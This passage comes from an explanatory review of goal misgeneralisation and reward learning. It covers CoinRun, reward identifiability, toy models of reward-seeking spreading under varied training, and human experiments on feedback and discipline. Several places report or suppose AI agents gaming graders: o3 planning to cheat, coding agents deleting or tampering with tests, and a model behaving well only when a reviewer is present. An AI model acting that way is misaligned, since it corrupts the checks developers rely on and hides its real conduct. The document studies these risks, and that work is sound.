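An agent may also learn a wrong goal because it can achieve that goal more often. In a game with keys and chests, agents earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that give them something to aim for more often. A designer who made feedback denser by rewarding each key, in order to speed up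 learning, would directly reinforce the substitute goal.

### What one sentence can add

Bayes' rule shows how a sentence of feedback could help a learner tell goals apart, as moving the coin does. An ideal learner trying to work out what its trainer wants in CoinRun might start with a probability of 0.3 for "get the coin", 0.6 for "go right" and 0.1 for other goals that fit the game so far. When new evidence arrives, the learner multiplies each probability by the probability of that evidence under the corresponding goal, then rescales the results to add up to one.

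A rewarded episode with the coin at the right is equally likely under all these goals, so the update multiplies every belief by the same number. Rescaling the beliefs to sum to 1 then cancels that number. A million such episodes leave the beliefs unchanged at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

Now the trainer says that the coin was the goal. Suppose a trainer who wants the coin would say this with probability 0.9, and a trainer with any other goal would say it with probability 0.05, perhaps through carelessness. Multiplying the belief in each goal by the matching probability gives 0.27, 0.03 and 0.005. These add up to 0.305, so the belief in "get the coin" rises to 0.27 ÷ 0.305, or about 0.89.

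The learner could learn nearly as much without language. Suppose it runs past a coin in the middle of a level, reaches the end and gets no reward. Let the probability of no reward be 0.95 if the trainer wants the coin, 0.05 if the trainer wants the agent to go right, and 0.5 for the mixture of other goals, some of which also concern the object in the middle.

| What the trainer wants | At the start | After any number of rewarded episodes, coin at the right | After the sentence | After one unrewarded run past a moved coin |
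|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Go right | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

*The last two columns start from the beliefs in the first, and rounding affects some totals.*

Moving the coin rules out "go right" just as effectively as the sentence does, but it rules out fewer of the other goals. A sentence that names the goal is evidence against all the alternatives at once, including ones the trainer never thought of. To get the same result from rewards, a trainer would have to anticipate each alternative and build a level that tests it.

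These beliefs are about the trainer's intention, and nothing in the calculation makes the learner adopt it. A learner could be 89% sure that its trainer wants the coin and still run to the end of the level. Real training also doesn't follow Bayes' rule. The CoinRun agent holds no beliefs about trainers and cannot read. A language model can read, but o3 planned to cheat on a task even though it could say that the user would object. The example therefore shows how an explanation can inform a learner that understands it, which is a necessary but not sufficient step towards the intended goal.

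### What each type of feedback can identify

Researchers have studied the same ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Langosco and colleagues draw on Amin and Singh's distinction between harmless and harmful ambiguity. Whether a coin is worth 10 points or 20 is a harmless ambiguity, because strategies rank the same either way and there is no need to know which number is right. Ambiguity is harmful when two goals, such as "get the coin" and "go right", lead to the same behaviour in every situation so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

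In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied many types of feedback. For each type, they derived the set of reward functions that would produce exactly the same data, so that even unlimited feedback of that type could not narrow the set.

They show that noise in a reviewer's comparisons can reveal how much better one attempt is than another, provided that the reviewer's errors follow the assumed formula. In the standard RLHF formula, if a reviewer prefers attempt A to attempt B 88% of the time, A leads by 2 points. A reviewer who never makes mistakes would prefer A every time, whether it leads by 2 points or by 200, so these comparisons give only the order of the attempts.

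A sparse reward and a dense one can express the same goal. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 1 point to CoinRun for each step to the right, subtracts 1 for each step to the left, and takes back the net bonus when the level ends. The agent now gets feedback at every step, but every complete attempt has the same total as before. This technique, called potential shaping, can speed up learning without changing which policies are best, so the more frequent feedback it provides gives no information about which goal the designer had in mind.

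Skalse and colleagues also show that whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the learner uses the inferred reward. Two reward functions may have the same best policy in one environment but different best policies in another. So any claim that a type of feedback identifies the goal well enough needs to specify which situations it covers.

*Reward-Rational (Implicit) Choice* (2020), by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, puts very different types of feedback into one formula. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice that a person makes from a set of options, and assumes that the person usually picks an option that suits their goal:

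P(*c* | *r*) = exp(β × *r*(*c*)) ÷ Σ exp(β × *r*(*c*′))

Here *c* is the option the person picked, *r*(*c*) is how good the corresponding behaviour is under reward function *r*, and the sum runs over all the options. β measures how reliably the person picks the better options. In a comparison, the options are two attempts. In a demonstration, they are all the attempts the demonstrator could have made, and in a correction, they are all the changes the person could have made to the learner's attempt. Switching a robot off is also a choice, between stopping it and letting it continue. If two options are worth 1 and 0 and β is 3, the person picks the better one about 95% of the time. Likelihoods like those in the coin example could come from this kind of calculation.

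The formula explains why a long demonstration can leave the goal open. An expert's run through a CoinRun level is one choice from a vast number of possible runs, so it conveys a lot about how to play. But an expert who wanted the coin would have made the same choice as one who wanted to reach the right-hand end. Jeon and colleagues add that a person's choice of one type of feedback over another is also informative. A trainer who halts a run at once probably saw something worse than one who waits to suggest an improvement.

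All this depends on the learner having an accurate model of the trainer. If it assumes the trainer considered options they never thought of, it will draw the wrong conclusions. For example, if no rule forbids deleting tests, a coding agent might infer that its developer doesn't mind, when the developer never considered the possibility. Methods such as imitation learning from language feedback avoid interpreting the critic's goal by turning a criticism into a better attempt for the model to copy, but the model is then trained on the improved attempt without being given the reason for it.

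### Whether one number is enough in principle

Researchers also dispute whether a scalar reward can express everything a trainer might want. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment could produce every ability associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. For instance, an animal would need many kinds of knowledge to gather food well in a complex world.

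Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that people and animals have several objectives that can conflict, and that agents should receive a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective. With a single number, the designer has to fix the trade-offs in advance. An agent that keeps the objectives separate can adapt faster when priorities change. They also thought a powerful agent that maximises one number would be dangerous, even if it turned out to be intelligent.

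A weighted average is a common way to combine scores into one reward, but it can rule out the option a developer would choose. Suppose a coding agent can write three programs. The first is fast but unreadable, and scores 10 for speed and 0 for clarity. The second is very clear but slow, and scores 0 for speed and 10 for clarity. The third scores 4 on both. A developer who needs at least some of each would choose the third, but no weighted average will pick it, because one of the other two always scores at least 5. A different formula can still give a single reward that favours the third program. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the third program gets 4 and the others get 0.

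Vamplew and colleagues make their strongest point about trade-offs that the designer cannot specify beforehand. Silver and colleagues hypothesise that reward can produce intelligence, which could be true even if the resulting agents had goals nobody intended.

Neither position resolves the problem in CoinRun, where a scalar reward expressed the intended goal perfectly. The problem came from the training levels, which always placed the coin at the right-hand end. Separate rewards for getting the coin and for staying alive would not have helped, because an agent that always ran to the right would still have scored as well on both as one that sought the coin.

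### How earlier goals shape later ones

When several goals fit the rewards equally well, something other than the rewards must determine which one the agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that navigate small mazes to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object, and others then trained on a second. Brown and Young tested all 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

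The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although training had never required them to choose. For each agent, Brown and Young scored the objects using its choices in some of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas colour had mattered more in Langosco and colleagues' maze. Which feature an agent favours therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up that are hard to foresee.

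Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second. If the two objects had a feature in common, that feature became more important to the agent and the new feature became less important. Brown and Young explain this with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for the value of each feature, and simulates how reinforcement learning would change them. In the simplest version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises those values until the object is attractive enough for the agent to reach it reliably.

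Suppose an object needs a value of 4, and all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross adds 2 to "red" and 2 to "cross". The agent then trains on a red ring, which already has a value of 2 because it is red, so training adds only 1 to "red" and 1 to "ring". The final values are 3 for "red", 2 for "cross" and 1 for "ring". Offered a blue cross and a blue ring, the agent should choose the cross about 73% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded only rings. If the training order were reversed, it would prefer the ring.

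The full method also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to a larger set of 298 agents, using the same 57 settings for every agent. It predicted the agents' preferences better than several alternatives did, and when fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it could predict the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences overall. All the agents used the same small image-processing network and the same algorithm, and each training sequence ran only once.

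### How a small lead grows

A language model starts reinforcement learning with habits from pretraining and imitation. Geodesic, a research group, used a toy model to show why these habits could matter so much. In the model, training pushes each strategy by its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which here is its reward minus the average. Two strategies with the same reward have the same advantage, but the more common one gets a bigger push and so pulls further ahead.

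Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for repairing code properly and 0 for failing, and either a wish to help the user or a wish to please the grader can lead it to succeed. At the start, 2% of attempts succeed through the wish to help, 1% succeed through the wish to please the grader, and 97% fail. Solving the model's equations shows that by the time 94% of attempts succeed, about 95% of the successes come from the wish to help. If the two starting percentages were swapped, about 95% would come from the wish to please the grader. The rewards and the success rate would be identical in both cases throughout, so a developer who watched only those would see no difference until the agent met a situation where the motives led to different actions.

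Chance also affects which motives a model ends up with. Each step of real training uses a limited sample of attempts, so a motive that happens to appear more often in the first few samples can become more common than the others. In Geodesic's simulations, runs with the same starting point ended up with quite different mixtures of motives, especially when batches were small and updates were large.

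Starting with a good strategy protects a model less when a bad strategy earns more reward. Geodesic considered a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and can cheat successfully on all of them. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the model first learns to do the tasks honestly. But cheating still earns more reward on average, and with enough further training the model switches to it.

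Explanations could therefore matter in a way that counting bits would miss, by changing which motives are common before reinforcement learning starts. This is one hope behind model spec midtraining, which teaches a model its spec and the reasons for it at an early stage. The toy model implies that this could work when good and bad motives earn the same reward, but would eventually fail if the grader kept rewarding cheating more. Geodesic warns that the toy model does not prove that language models behave this way. Its strategies compete directly and share no parameters, whereas an update to a real model can affect many habits at once. However, Geodesic cites an experiment in which Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) gave language models a mixture of habits in advance and saw reinforcement learning produce similar dynamics.

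### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

The goal of getting whatever the grader rewards fits the feedback in every environment. Moving the coin separates "get the coin" from "go right", but an agent that wants the coin and an agent that seeks reward will both follow it to its new place. More varied environments can separate these two agents only where the grader is wrong, and in those cases the reward favours the reward-seeking agent.

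Other motives can survive in the same way. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of an agent that wants a high reward number in its log files. Training reinforces this motive if the agent's best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the logged number and the reward used in training, but not if the agent edits the files without affecting that reward.

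*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy model of when reward-seeking should spread. It divides a model's attempts into those in which the model reasons about how to get reward and those in which it relies on local skill, meaning habits suited to the particular environment. If *p* is the share of reward-seeking attempts, the expected reward is:

*p* × (average reward when reward-seeking) + (1 − *p*) × (average reward from local skill)

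Training can raise this total by making reward-seeking more common or by improving the local skill. Suppose reward-seeking attempts earn an average reward of 0.7, other attempts earn 0.5, and only one attempt in a thousand is reward-seeking. If both are equally easy to learn, the initial push on *p*, the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, is about 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. The push on the local skill is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is 1,250 times larger. The local skill can therefore improve enough to remove reward-seeking's advantage long before reward-seeking becomes common.

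Training on many environments can favour reward-seeking over local skills. Suppose that reasoning about reward carries over fully from one environment to the next, while local skills do not carry over at all. If 1,250 environments share the same total amount of training, each local skill gets a small fraction of the practice, but reward-seeking benefits from all of it. Training then reinforces the two about equally. By this rough calculation, a tendency that is ten times rarer at the start needs ten times as many environments to become dominant. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, the boundary between the two outcomes was close to a straight line when initial rarity and number of environments were both on logarithmic scales.

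The theoretical model relies heavily on the assumption that reward-seeking transfers better than other skills. Arithmetic is also useful in many environments, so varied training should favour it too, without making a language model seek reward. Reasoning about reward might take extra effort, or it might succeed only by drawing on the local skills it is supposed to replace. The theoretical model also assumes that local skills improve quickly. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* found that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a language model uses each reasoning pattern, while each pattern's success rate stays fairly stable. If motives behave like those patterns, local skills would catch up more slowly, giving even a rare motive with a higher reward more time to spread.

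To test such arguments, researchers need to measure the pressures in actual training runs. For any small step of training that follows the reward gradient, calculus gives the change in how common a trait is:

change in P(trait) ≈ η × ∇P(trait) · ∇J

Here η is the step size, J is the expected reward, and each ∇ is the direction in which to move the parameters to increase the quantity after it. The trait becomes more common if the two directions are broadly similar. This can happen even if the trait contributes nothing to the reward, as long as the parameter changes that improve performance also strengthen the trait.

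*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for such pressures. The framework is meant to identify which parts of training make a misaligned trait more common, so that developers can address the cause and not just the resulting behaviour. Apollo Research and its co-authors verified it across different reinforcement learning pipelines.

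*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If that holds for leading models, the easy remedy from CoinRun, more varied environments, would make a model less likely to confuse the coin with the end of the level but more likely to learn to look for whatever earns reward. The evidence from language models is mixed so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of o3 from later in training sided more with their grader, while vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

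## Experiments with people: how humans teach and learn

An explanation can show a learner which of several goals the teacher has in mind, but only if the learner treats feedback as a message from someone with a purpose. People teach as though learners will interpret feedback this way, even when they can only reward or punish.

### Rewards meant as messages

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) paid people online to train a virtual dog. The dog started in one corner of a three-by-three grid and was supposed to follow a path to a house in the opposite corner, four steps away, without entering the garden. After each step, the participant chose a response on a scale from −1 (an electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

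Suppose a participant praises each step along the path (+0.5), gives treats when the dog enters the house (+1), and ignores steps backwards. A dog that takes praise to mean "that was right" soon learns the route, but a dog that maximises reward can earn more by staying outside. From the tile next to the house, going in earns 1 and ends the exercise, while stepping back and then forward again earns 0.5 and can be repeated forever. If each step of delay makes a reward worth 10% less, the repeated praise is worth about 2.4 in total, so the dog never goes in. Ho and colleagues call this loop a positive reward cycle.

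In the first experiment, 36 of 39 participants gave feedback that contained at least one such loop. Some loops passed through the garden and so included some punishment. Ho and colleagues counted these only if the participant's own answers implied that a dog would enjoy the whole sequence. One six-step circuit, up the path and back to the start through the garden, earned an average of +1.20. Fifteen participants mostly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction.

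Ho and colleagues then had 540 people train algorithms that learned from their feedback in real time. Some of the algorithms treated the feedback as evidence about which route the teacher wanted, and others treated it as a reward to maximise. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the first kind reliably learned to enter the house. Participants didn't reduce their praise when an algorithm began to exploit it. Algorithms that planned ahead were harder to train than those that formed habits, because they were better at finding the loops that earned praise. A simulated teacher that rewarded only arrival at the house and punished wrong steps could train every algorithm, so the task itself was learnable. The results were similar when the learner on the screen was a four-year-old boy.

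Potential shaping, the technique that adds step-by-step bonuses to CoinRun without changing the goal, avoids these loops by subtracting for each backward step the bonus it gave for the forward one. Most of Ho and colleagues' teachers gave the bonus without taking it back. So a developer who trains a model to maximise the total of people's step-by-step praise is using the praise in a way that those people did not intend. Comparisons between whole attempts, as in RLHF, avoid this problem. The teachers in the study were untrained, and a professional animal trainer might have noticed the loops sooner.

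People seem to see punishment partly as a message. *Punishment*, a set of experiments on whether punishment works as an incentive or a message, found that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval but costs the offender nothing to work as well as one that imposes a cost.

A learner that interprets feedback can still misread it if the teacher is mistaken about the facts. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, ran a randomised trial with 211 people who gave feedback on an agent's movement through a grid. Written instructions changed what participants believed about how the grid worked, and these beliefs affected their feedback whether they compared routes, corrected them or switched the agent off. An algorithm that assumes its teachers understand the grid would treat such an error as a preference. A reviewer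 who wrongly believes that a test is obsolete might approve its deletion, and the approval alone would not reveal the mistake.

### Showing, instructing and describing

Demonstrations also change when the demonstrator means to teach. *Showing versus Doing* (2016) asked some people to complete a navigation task and others to show a learner how it worked. Those teaching visited a greater variety of tiles and revisited tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those just doing the task. These detours waste steps but help to signal which tiles are safe. Recordings of experts at work, a common source of demonstrations for AI, would not contain detours made for a learner's benefit.

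Complicated rules are hard to convey even by deliberate demonstration. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired 416 people as teachers and learners in a game about collecting coloured shapes. Only the teacher could see which shapes gained a point and which lost one. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. Both methods worked for a simple rule, such as "blue is good". When the rule depended on combinations of colour, shape and fill, learners who received messages understood it more accurately, while those who watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one.

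A second experiment with 568 people tested why language helped. Sumers and colleagues hid the colours and shapes from some teachers, leaving them able to see only where the valuable objects were. These teachers gave directions such as "top left" instead of rules about features, and their learners did much worse. Hiding the features barely affected demonstrations. The advantage of language therefore came from naming the relevant feature, which lets learners apply the rule to new objects. Teachers did not have to say why blue was good, so the experiments support giving more informative feedback but don't show that giving reasons helps.

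Teaching through language can also leave out information. In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers named the most valuable objects straight away but identified the worthless ones much later or never.

How far a message generalises also depends on what kind of message it is. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, distinguish an instruction, such as "pick the spotted red mushroom", from a description, such as "blue mushrooms are bad". If a learner will make *H* choices after hearing one message, they define the usefulness of the message as:

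(1 ÷ *H*) × value for the present choice + (1 − 1 ÷ *H*) × average value for later choices

Suppose an instruction is worth 1.7 now but only 0.3 on each later choice, because the same mushroom may not be there. A description is worth 1.2 now and 0.9 on each later choice. The instruction is better for a single choice, but over four choices it averages 0.65 and the description averages about 0.98.

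Sumers and colleagues asked 99 people to guide tourists who would visit one known mushroom patch and up to three unknown ones. Participants mostly gave instructions when the tourist would visit only the known patch, and descriptions when the tourist would later have to choose alone. A simulated learner that took into account why the guide had chosen each message earned an average of 0.94 on future choices, compared with 0.79 for one that interpreted the same messages literally. The guides chose from a fixed menu, and the learner started with the meaning of every phrase, so the experiment left out much of the difficulty of real language.

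When people can write whatever feedback they like, they often give a simple evaluation, such as "good job". In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021) recorded 104 pairs of people playing a similar collecting game. The teacher's feedback included an evaluation in 63% of rounds, described valuable features in 34%, and said what the learner should have done in 6%. Teachers began with descriptions and moved to evaluations as the learner improved. This order makes sense because "good job" is informative only when the learner has just done something worth repeating.

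They then built three programs that inferred the teacher's preferences from such messages, and paired them with 148 new teachers. The best program reached 43% of the maximum score on average, compared with 44% for human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. This program treated anything the teacher didn't mention as probably unimportant. When they trained it on one type of message at a time and tested it on 100 new levels, it scored 58% with descriptions, 50% with evaluations and 32% with corrections.

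### Asking people which features matter

A preference comparison can easily include a little of this descriptive information. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred and which features had decided their choice. If someone chooses a mushroom for its colour and doesn't mention its weight, the program treats the choice as unchanged when the two weights are swapped, and adds the swapped version to the training data as a new comparison. With six features, only one of which matters, a single answer can become 32 comparisons. The swaps break coincidental links between features, as moving the coin does in CoinRun, but nobody has to arrange a new level for each coincidence.

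Peng and colleagues tested this with 36 people, 12 for each type of question. Reward models trained on the answers needed fewer comparisons than ordinary RLHF to become accurate, especially when only one feature mattered. Participants who described the important features did not report significantly more frustration than those who only compared mushrooms, although 12 people per group is too few to rule out a moderate extra burden. The researchers also assigned the participants' preferences. People may be less reliable at naming what drives their own choices, and a feature they forget to mention would produce 32 misleading comparisons.

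Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, also attached a stated reason to each preference. Their reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as other methods in situations unlike the training data. In both methods, the reason identifies which feature of an option mattered, but not why that feature is worth caring about. A developer explaining the purpose of tests to a coding agent would be giving the second kind of reason.

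### What students learn from different feedback

*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combines 435 education studies on feedback, with about 61,000 participants. It reports effects in standard deviations, written *d*. For each average effect, the last column below shows the share of students without the feedback whom an average student who received it would outperform, assuming normally distributed scores.

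| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Average effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | Share outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 | 59% |
| Correction | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 | 68% |
| High-information feedback | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 | 84% |

This ranking is what we would expect if richer feedback works better, but it compares different studies. Nobody assigned students at random across the three rows, and the studies differ in subject, age and quality. Effects also varied widely within each row. Across the whole collection, studies that only measured students before and after feedback found larger effects (0.63) than studies with a control group (0.42), and journal articles reported larger effects than dissertations. "High-information" feedback also combines correction with help in monitoring one's own attention, emotions or motivation,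 so the 0.99 does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

Feedback can also do harm. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, found an average effect of about 0.4, but around a third of the effects were negative. Feedback that included praise had an average effect of only 0.09, compared with 0.34 for feedback without praise. They argue that feedback works less well when it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. In Wisniewski and colleagues' data, 17% of effects were negative. Among effects on motivation, 21% were negative, and 86% of the feedback behind those negative effects consisted of uninformative rewards or punishments.

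The meta-analysis *Effects of Feedback in a Computer-Based Learning Environment on Students' Learning Outcomes* (Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen, 2015) comes closer to isolating the effect of explanations. Telling students only whether an answer was right had an average effect size of 0.05. The average was 0.32 for giving the correct answer and 0.49 for elaborated feedback, such as an explanation. The advantage of elaborated feedback was greatest for tasks that required more than recall.

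Randomised experiments avoid the problem of comparing different studies. Lipnevich and Smith (2009), in *Effects of Differential Feedback on Students' Examination Performance*, had 464 college students write an essay and then revise it after receiving different combinations of detailed comments, a grade and praise. Detailed comments produced the largest improvement, and they worked best without a grade or praise.

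### Explanations and new situations

Butler, Godbole and Marsh (2013) compared feedback with and without explanations in *Explanation Feedback Is Better Than Correct Answer Feedback for Promoting Transfer of Learning*. Students read passages, answered questions and received the correct answer, the correct answer with an explanation, or no feedback. Two days later, the two groups that had received feedback did equally well on repeated questions, but the group given explanations did better on new questions that required them to apply the same ideas.

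Learners can also benefit from explaining things themselves. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed people eight pictures of robots from two categories. Body shape matched the category for six of the robots, but a less obvious difference in the feet matched it for all eight. People asked to explain why each robot belonged to its category discovered the rule about feet more often than people asked to describe the robots, think aloud or study freely. Everyone saw the same pictures and category labels, so the extra learning came from what people did with the feedback.

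Williams and Lombrozo suggest that explaining makes people look for a pattern that covers every case, which can mislead them when the pattern has exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder gave people categories with such exceptions, and those who explained learned the exceptions less well because they kept applying the pattern. Explaining therefore leads people to apply a lesson to more cases, which helps only if the lesson is right. None of these experiments tested motivation, so they don't show whether a student who can apply an idea to a new question also cares about it.

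### Parents' reasons and children's values

Researchers who study discipline ask whether children behave well when nobody is watching, which is similar to asking whether a model adopts its trainers' goals. The psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished power assertion, such as punishment and threats, from induction, in which a parent explains how the child's behaviour affects others. Hoffman and Saltzstein (1967), in *Parent Discipline and the Child's Moral Development*, found that middle-class children whose mothers used more induction showed more signs of internalising moral standards, such as guilt after wrongdoing. Frequent power assertion was associated with fewer such signs. The pattern was much weaker for fathers and in working-class families.

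Gershoff's 2002 meta-analysis, *Corporal Punishment by Parents and Associated Child Behaviors and Experiences*, found a similar contrast for physical punishment. Children who received it were more likely to comply immediately (*d* = 1.13, from only five studies) but showed less moral internalisation (*d* = −0.33). A child could therefore obey in front of a parent but behave worse when the parent is away, much as a reward-seeking coding agent might avoid tampering with tests only when it expects a reviewer.

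However, nearly all the evidence on internalisation is correlational. Parents may reason more with children who are easy to reason with, and punish defiant children more. Parents also pass on genes that affect their children's temperament, and those who explain tend to differ from those who punish in warmth, income and much else. Grusec and Goodnow (1994) argued in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values* that no method works uniformly. A child has to understand the parent's message correctly and then accept it, and different conditions affect each step. The two steps correspond to knowing what a trainer wants and being motivated by it.

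Two laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenters chose the discipline. In *Effectiveness of Punishment as an Interaction of Intensity, Timing, Agent Nurturance, and Cognitive Structuring* (Parke, 1969), young boys heard a loud noise when they touched attractive toys, and some were also given a reason for the rule. When later left alone with the toys, the boys who had heard a reason touched them less. The loudness and timing of the noise also made less difference to how these boys behaved. This is good evidence that giving a reason can make punishment more effective, though the experiment tested only one rule over a short time.

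In *Long-Term Behavioral Effects of Cognitive Dissonance*, Freedman (1965) forbade boys to play with a toy robot, using either a mild or a severe threat. Weeks later, another adult let them play with anything. Most of the boys who had heard the severe threat played with the robot, compared with about a third of those who had heard the mild one. This difference could not be seen in their initial behaviour, because all the boys had obeyed at first. Freedman interpreted the result to mean that boys who obeyed without much pressure came to believe they did not want to play with the robot. If so, strong incentives can prevent a learner from forming its own reasons for behaving well.

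### When a reward weakens interest

The overjustification effect is a related finding about rewards. In *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) studied preschool children who already liked drawing. They promised some of them a certificate for drawing, surprised others with the same certificate afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, with no reward on offer, the children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had received a surprise. Since the promised and surprise rewards were identical, the difference must have come from what the children thought they were drawing for.

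Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments of this kind in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. Tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on an activity (*d* = −0.34), while positive verbal feedback increased it (*d* = 0.33). Deci and colleagues attribute the difference to whether people experience a reward as an attempt to control them or as information about their competence. Ho and colleagues loosely relate this to their distinction between reward as reinforcement and reward as communication.

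Cameron and Pierce read the same literature differently. Their 1994 analysis, *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation*, found no general harm from rewards. Their 2001 update with Banko, *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation: The Myth Continues*, found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks. Rewards reduced interest in enjoyable tasks mainly when they were tangible, expected and only loosely tied to performance. Much of the dispute is about how to group the studies and whether to average results from dull tasks with those from enjoyable ones. Both sides find that a promised material reward can reduce interest in something people already enjoy.

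The implications for AI are less clear. The preschoolers knew about the certificate before they drew, and could see it as their reason for drawing. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the reward changes the model's parameters after the attempt, and the model's input may never include a description of the reward. A model can still infer from its tasks that a grader exists, but the mechanism Deci and colleagues propose also requires a prior interest and a wish for autonomy. The human results are a reason to test models when no grader is present, but they do not predict what those tests will find.

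### How far the comparison with AI goes

People learn many things from far less data than AI systems do, and language is the clearest case. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) estimates that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while a large language model may train on 10 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times more. Sparse or scalar feedback cannot be the cause of this gap, because pretraining already shows the model the right next token at every position. Children also see and touch the things that words refer to and talk to people about them, which enriches their experience as well as their feedback.

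Video games allow a fairer comparison, since people and programs can play for the same score. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) notes that an early DeepMind agent practised each Atari game for about 924 hours, while the people it was compared with had about two. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called EfficientZero, which trained on two hours of play per game and beat the human reference score in the median game. Its only outside feedback was still the game's score, but it also learned to predict what would happen next and used those predictions to plan. The almost five-hundredfold reduction in practice therefore did not require a teacher who gave corrections or reasons.

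Prior knowledge accounts for much of the human advantage. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) redrew a simple game so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked like familiar objects. The rules and rewards stayed the same, but people took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of about 2. Like an adult learner, a language model starts post-training with extensive knowledge, which is why it can make sense of a written correction.

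People also learn with help from parents and teachers, who choose tasks of suitable difficulty and change their feedback as the learner improves, as the teachers in Sumers and colleagues' study did when they moved from descriptions to praise. A school student who learns quickly from an explanation has usually had years of lessons that prepared them to understand it, so a comparison that counts only the final explanation leaves out most of the teaching.

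People do learn from reward signals. Neuroscientists have found that dopamine neurons carry a signal resembling the difference between expected and actual reward, a quantity that many reinforcement learning algorithms use. Praise and a good reputation activate some of the same brain areas as food or money. Ho and colleagues reconcile this with their own results by separating how the brain represents reward from how a person learns what is rewarding. A child may first infer what a parent means by a smile and then value the approved behaviour through the ordinary reward system. On this account, interpreting a message and responding to a scalar signal are two parts of one process. In an earlier paper, *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) also treated learning from other people's rewards as a different problem from learning from the physical world.

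Evolution has also shaped what that reward system responds to. In *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats flavoured water and set off a light and a noise when they drank it. Rats that were then made sick later avoided the flavour, while those that were given an electric shock avoided the light and noise. Because the flavour and the light had occurred together, the rats could not tell from the punishment alone which to avoid. They relied on an inborn bias, which is usually right because food is more likely than a light to cause sickness. Similar biases may keep human learners from some wrong goals without richer feedback.

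In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes proposes that most of the brain learns from experience, while older structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives, including social ones. Under this theory, adults' values depend on these drives as well as on upbringing. An AI system given the same upbringing without comparable drives could understand human values and still not share them. Nobody has identified the full set of human social drives or reproduced them in a machine. A language model also differs from Byrnes's hypothetical system because it has learned from text written by people with such drives, and it may imitate the motives expressed in that text.

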